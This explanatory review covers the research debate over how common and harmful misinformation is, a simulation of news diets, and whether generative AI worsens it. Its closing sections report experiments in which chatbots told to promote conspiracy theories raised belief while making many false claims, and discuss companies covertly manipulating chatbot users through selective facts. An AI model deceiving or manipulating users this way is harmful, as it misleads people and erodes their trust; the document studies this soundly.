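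In Scientific American's *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away ‘Fake News’*, Allen and Rand accept that fake news is rare and that studies have found little sign that it changes political behaviour. But they would broaden the definition of misinformation to include misleading headlines in mainstream outlets and false statements by politicians, which would make it far more common and influential. Accurate reporting can also be used to support false narratives. *Scientists demonstrate how reliable news sources are weaponized to spread falsehoods* (Petrova, 2026) describes research showing that people who often share fake news also share particular articles from reputable outlets that fit the same narratives.

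A broader definition is harder to apply because people disagree about what is misleading. Allen and Rand suggest deciding this with experiments that measure how content changes people's beliefs. That would identify harmful content, but it would also make it partly true by definition that misinformation changes beliefs. Researchers testing Mercier and Altay's claim that these effects are weak could then ask only how large they are, not whether they exist.

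Altay is closer to Allen and Rand on this point than the dispute over definitions suggests. According to Angelo's summary of the 2026 review, a few politicians, influencers and other public figures give misinformation most of its visibility and legitimacy. Stopping one account with a million followers from spreading a falsehood prevents as much potential exposure as stopping 5,000 users with 200 followers each. If public figures do play this role, lists of unreliable websites are a poor guide to the misinformation Altay considers most important.

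### Symptom or cause: the case of vaccine refusal

Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2025) disputed both parts of the argument in *Why misinformation must not be ignored*, published in *American Psychologist*. They reviewed the literature and concluded that misinformation isn't negligible under reasonably inclusive definitions, and that it causes changes in important beliefs and behaviours. In a 2024 preprint of the article, they granted that misinformation can also be a symptom of deeper social problems.

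Altay and Mercier (2026), in *Misinformation is a symptom*, agree that misinformation shouldn't be ignored and that it shapes the particular false beliefs people hold, such as the belief that vaccines cause autism. But they deny that this shows misinformation causes people to refuse vaccines. In their view, mistrust and polarisation explain both why people accept misinformation and why they behave in ways that others blame on it. Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause*, reply that social problems make people more receptive to misinformation, which then worsens those problems, so a fair estimate of its impact has to include indirect effects.

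Suppose a parent distrusts health authorities, reads that vaccines cause autism and refuses a vaccine. Altay and Mercier's account implies that the distrust caused both the belief and the refusal. If the parent had never seen the autism claim, they would probably have refused anyway and given another reason. Removing misinformation should therefore change what people say about vaccines much more than how many get vaccinated.

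Tay and colleagues' account implies that some parents are wary but undecided, and that a false story can lead them to refuse vaccination. Removing such stories should then raise vaccination rates even if distrust stays the same at first. If the stories also increase distrust, rates should keep rising as trust recovers. A three-month experiment would end before much of that gain occurred.

In a 2022 book chapter, *Do Cultural Misbeliefs Cause Costly Behavior?*, Mercier and Altay explain why a false belief might have little effect on behaviour. They distinguish intuitive beliefs, which guide what people think and do, from reflective beliefs, which have only a limited influence. Someone who intuitively believed that a restaurant was holding children captive would try to rescue them, whereas someone who believed it reflectively might only post an angry comment. They argue that most widespread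 false beliefs are reflective and rarely lead directly to costly actions. They also observe that different cultures use different false beliefs to justify similar behaviour, which suggests that the behaviour comes first.

The argument is strongest for actions that take effort or courage. Refusing a vaccine takes neither, at least at the time, so even a weak belief might lead an undecided person to refuse.

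No study has settled which account describes vaccine refusal better. The Meta experiment found what Altay and Mercier's account predicts, but it measured political attitudes rather than vaccination, and it removed only some of the misinformation. In Allen, Watts and Rand's randomized experiments, the headlines themselves lowered people's intention to vaccinate, which counts against the strongest version of the symptom view. The experiments didn't track who was later vaccinated. An American Psychological Association panel noted a lack of direct experimental evidence on harm to health. It cited a finding that countries more exposed to foreign disinformation campaigns had lower vaccine uptake, but such campaigns may also find larger audiences where mistrust is already high.

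The disagreement affects what governments and platforms should do. Altay's 2026 review (an earlier version was titled *How Effective Are Interventions Against Misinformation?*) recommends reducing the demand for misinformation by building trust in reliable sources and strengthening democratic institutions. Tay and colleagues would match the remedy to the behaviour, the setting and the kind of misinformation, which could include acting against the content itself.

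Some critics now put less weight on persuasion. Ecker, Spearing and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation as strategy*, argue that misinformation also works by weakening shared standards of truth and spreading distrust. Studies that only measure belief in particular false claims would miss these effects. The Meta experiment measured trust in the media and found no change, but it couldn't test for damage that builds up over years.

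### Little evidence from outside rich democracies

Nearly all the exposure data come from the United States and Europe. Angelo objects that misinformation may be more common in poorer countries, and that advice to trust reliable sources is useless where such sources barely exist or the state controls them. Lists of unreliable outlets would also be harder to draw up there, since the national broadcaster might be the least reliable outlet. Altay acknowledges that his evidence is mostly Western. *Misinformed about misinformation* points out that the gap is hard to close, partly because researchers struggle to find funding for work outside Western countries. Yesilaltay's CV lists studies from Brazil, India and Pakistan, but they test corrections and fact-checks rather than measuring how much misinformation people there see.

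## A simulation of news diets, and its extension to generative AI

If misinformation makes up only a few per cent of the news people see, persuading them to reject it can't make them much better informed. *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* (Acerbi, Altay and Mercier, 2022) uses a simple computer model based on this idea to compare the benefits of getting people to reject misinformation with those of getting them to accept reliable news. A year later, Mercier and Altay used the result to argue that generative AI would change little.

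### How the model works

The model follows 1,000 simulated people over 1,000 time steps. A few of them see a lot of news and most see little, as in real life. Each news item counts as reliable or as misinformation depending on its source, and each person has some probability of accepting it. The researchers count the reliable items people accept, subtract the misinformation they accept, and express the result as a percentage of all the news people see.

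The expected score depends on three numbers. Prevalence (C) is the share of news that is misinformation, which the researchers set at 5%, near the top of the exposure estimates. The acceptance rates are 60% for reliable news (Br) and 30% for misinformation (Bm), roughly what people accept in headline experiments. The score is then:

100 × [(1 − C) × Br − C × Bm] = 100 × [0.95 × 0.6 − 0.05 × 0.3] = 55.5

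If people stopped accepting misinformation, the score would rise to 57.0. If they instead accepted 61% of reliable news rather than 60%, it would rise to 56.45. Raising Br by C × Bm / (1 − C), or about 1.6 percentage points, would increase the score as much as ending all acceptance of misinformation.

Acerbi, Altay and Mercier report a break-even of one point, not 1.6. Their paper doesn't contain this formula or explain the gap, but their method suggests a likely reason. The simulation draws each person's acceptance rate from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points and cuts the curve off at 0% and 100%. When the researchers set the average to zero, the cut-off removes all the negative values, and the remaining values average about 8%. The simulated people therefore still accept some misinformation. Allowing for the cut-off brings the formula close to all three of the paper's results:

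| Prevalence | Initial acceptance of misinformation | Break-even from the formula | Break-even with the cut-off | Rise reported in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 1.6 points | 1.2 points | 1 point |
| 10% | 30% | 3.3 points | 2.5 points | 3 points |
| 5% | 90% | 4.7 points | 4.2 points | 4 points |

The discrepancy hardly affects the argument, since 1.6 points is still much smaller than a 30-point fall in acceptance of misinformation. Reliable news is 19 times as common as misinformation in the model, so a one-point change in acceptance of reliable news affects the score 19 times as much. A campaign that makes people warier of all news can therefore backfire. Cutting acceptance of misinformation by ten points adds 0.5 to the score, but cutting acceptance of reliable news by just one point subtracts 0.95.

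The model doesn't include the effort or money needed to achieve any of these changes. The researchers call building trust in good sources "a daunting task", and the evidence they cite on how to do it is preliminary. In several experiments, boxes explaining how and why journalists covered a story made people see the outlet as more credible. Labels rating the reliability of news sources often had no effect.

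The source-level definition also causes trouble here, because accepting the misleading implication of the *Chicago Tribune* vaccine story would raise the score.

### If falsehoods do more harm than truths do good

The score gives equal weight to the harm of accepting a falsehood and the benefit of accepting a true story. If an accepted falsehood instead does w times as much harm, the break-even rise in acceptance of reliable news is also w times as large, or about 1.6 × w points. That acceptance starts at 60%, so it can rise by at most 40 points. If w is above about 25, even full acceptance of reliable news would do less good than ending acceptance of misinformation.

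Acerbi, Altay and Mercier reply that for every piece of misinformation, there could be a piece of reliable information that counters it. If believing that a vaccine is deadly does great harm, believing that it is safe does as much good, so high stakes should also raise the value of reliable news.

This reply works only if matching truths are common enough, and most reliable news concerns other things, such as football or the weather. If each piece of misinformation has one matching true story with the same high stakes, and all other news keeps its ordinary weight, the break-even is about 17 points with w at 25 and approaches 30 as w grows. That is lower than with no matching truths, but still far above one point. The original result holds only if matching truths outnumber dangerous falsehoods by about 19 to one.

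Benefits and harms may also be unequal for the same person. For example, someone who already plans to get vaccinated gains little from another accurate article about vaccine safety but could lose a lot by believing a false one.

The researchers also tested whether misinformation could do indirect damage. In one version of the model, accepting misinformation made people more likely to reject reliable news. Even when this effect was 100 times as strong as the opposite one, people still accepted reliable news more often than misinformation. Most of the damage came from lost trust in reliable news, the kind of harm Ecker and his co-authors stress.

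### Three fears about generative AI

Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT produce text, images, audio or video on request. Mercier and Altay worked with Felix Simon, who studies AI and journalism, to examine the fear that these systems would make misinformation much worse. Their paper, *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023), considers the quantity, quality and personalization of misinformation.

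They argue that demand limits how much misinformation people consume, even though AI can produce far more of it. False stories were already plentiful and free, and most people ignored them. The heaviest consumers differ from other people in their distrust of institutions or strong partisanship, not in their access to false stories. People also have limited attention, so another thousand articles may go unread.

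AI can also make falsehoods more convincing. But Photoshop had long let people fake photographs, and many propagandists still preferred to crop a real picture or present it out of context. A more polished fake may look less authentic. Most people would never see the improved misinformation, and journalists could use the same tools to improve reliable news.

AI can personalize a message for its reader, but somebody still has to pay to deliver it. In 2023, language models also had little information about individual users, and studies of targeted political advertising had found small effects that varied with the context.

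According to the paper, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable content to tip the balance towards misinformation. The authors cite their 2022 model for this figure, which matches the ratio of reliable news to misinformation, (1 − C)/C. The ratio is 19 when misinformation makes up 5% of the news and 99 when it makes up 1%. Even if people came to believe all the misinformation they saw, a rise of 3.7 points in their acceptance of reliable news would offset the effect.

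The calculation assumes that people keep seeing the same proportion of misinformation. But more appealing stories usually attract more clicks and shares, which would increase that proportion. Each extra percentage point of misinformation lowers the score by 0.9, nearly as much as a one-point rise in acceptance of reliable news adds. If misinformation grew to 20% of the news, the required ratio would fall from 19 to 4.

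The 2022 paper partly answers this objection. In another version of the model, accepting an item made more items of the same kind appear. Misinformation took over only when this feedback was 100 times stronger for misinformation than for reliable news, which the authors consider highly unrealistic. But they modelled a news diet, and a private conversation with a chatbot doesn't come from a listed news source, so the usual exposure studies would miss it.

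Mercier was even less worried in a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. When asked whether AI would make public debate worse, he replied, "I don't think we should worry", though he admitted knowing little about language models. He thought any gain in persuasion would most likely come from personalization. He suggested that the philosopher Peter Singer would persuade more readers if he could answer each one's objections in person. But few people would spend the time, and an argument made for one reader is hard to pass on to others.

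### What happened in the 2024 elections

Many commentators expected AI-generated fakes to disrupt the elections of 2024. Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed what happened in *Don't Panic (Yet)* and found that AI had played a small part in the misinformation that researchers and fact-checkers identified:

- In India, fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages contained AI-generated content.
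- In Britain, researchers confirmed 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) during the general election. They found 11 in the EU and French elections combined.
- In the United States, about 6% of the election misinformation collected by the News Literacy Project involved AI.
- Meta reported that AI produced less than 1% of the fact-checked election misinformation on its platforms worldwide.

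The best-known possible exception came from Slovakia. Two days before the 2023 parliamentary election, a fake recording that seemed to show a pro-European candidate plotting electoral fraud went viral, and a pro-Russian candidate won. Simon and Altay think distrust of institutions and existing pro-Russian feeling probably explain both the recording's success and the election result.

These counts are good evidence against a flood of viral deepfakes. They are weaker evidence about AI-written text, which is hard to recognise, and they don't cover private conversations with chatbots. Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections but not subtler ones.

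### Chatbots that argue for falsehoods

In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier briefly considered whether chatbots might befriend people and then feed them misinformation, but set the possibility aside as "entirely speculative". According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), hundreds of millions of people now talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, including about politics. Political campaigns and covert influence operations also reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with the public.

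In 2025, Simon and Altay argued that even romantic partners rarely change each other's politics, so an AI companion probably wouldn't either. But they noted that people tend to choose partners who already agree with them. Such couples provide little evidence about the effect of a companion that someone has set up to change a user's mind.

Mercier and Altay think people can be persuaded, since open vigilance should make them receptive to good arguments. They used chatbots to test this before ChatGPT existed. After a 2021 study on COVID-19 vaccines, Altay, Schwartz and colleagues (2022) built a chatbot that answered common objections to genetically modified food. In *Scaling up Interactive Argumentation by Providing Counterarguments with a Chatbot*, they report that its arguments made people's attitudes much more positive. Reading all the same arguments at once also improved attitudes. These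 results support Mercier's theory because the arguments were sound. A harder test of the theory is whether a chatbot can persuade people with false arguments.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of chatbot persuasion, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults each discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, which in most cases had been instructed to change the participant's mind. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted opinions by about nine points on a 100-point scale, compared with six points for a short message written by the same model. More than a third of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

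Giving the models information about the person they were talking to added only 0.43 points, which supports the doubts about personalization in the 2023 paper. The results also support Mercier's remark about Peter Singer, in which he described someone who answers objections, because conversation persuaded people more than a fixed message did.

The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and the methods that increased persuasion tended to reduce accuracy. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to emphasise facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling another model to invent information didn't make it significantly more persuasive, but this was a weak test of whether people notice falsehoods, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

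Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Each person then discussed the theory with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

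| Chatbot | Rise in belief when told to argue for the theory | Fall in belief when told to argue against it | False claims when told to argue for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points | 40.7% |
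| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points | 82.1% |

The chatbots had no consistent advantage when arguing against the theories unless the researchers told them to be accurate. A seventh chatbot, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points.

This is awkward for Mercier and Altay's position. In 2025, Simon and Altay suggested that language models might be more persuasive on average when strong evidence supported their case. They left the question open, and Costello and colleagues found little sign of such an advantage in average belief. People can't easily check a dozen specific claims during a short conversation, so invented evidence can persuade them as well as real evidence.

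Truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. When a second chatbot corrected the first one's false claims, belief fell below its starting level. But the second chatbot made the correction immediately and had access to the whole conversation. Few people would get such a correction in ordinary life. The study also included only people who were initially unsure, and firm sceptics might be harder to convince.

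The biggest difference was in what people said they would share. In the last experiment, 1,272 participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. After chatbots argued against a theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for a theory, that proportion rose by less than nine points. Neither increase was statistically significant, nor was the change with Gemini.

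Costello and colleagues suggest that people may be more cautious about posting something that could be false, partly because it could hurt their reputation. This fits Altay and Mercier's explanation of why few people share fake news, although no one published these posts. Someone can also act on a false belief without posting about it, for example by refusing a vaccine.

### From paid studies to ordinary life

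Participants in these experiments were paid and had to talk to the chatbot. Outside a study, a campaign has to get people to start a political conversation and keep them interested. If a chatbot shifts opinions by ten points but only 1% of voters talk to it, average opinion moves by a tenth of a point. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the difficulty of attracting and holding people's attention may be the main limit on AI persuasion. Simon and Altay cite research that found traditional campaign methods easier to use on a large scale.

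The limit applies less to a company with a popular chatbot, which already has people's attention, than to a political party or foreign government, which has to compete for it. Simon and Altay accept that such a company might manipulate its users, but they expect people to notice all but the subtlest attempts, which would lead to a public backlash and action by regulators. Subtle attempts might still work. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it could still raise belief in a conspiracy theory by selecting facts and leaving out their context. Even if fact-checkers could see such a conversation, they would find few false statements to flag.
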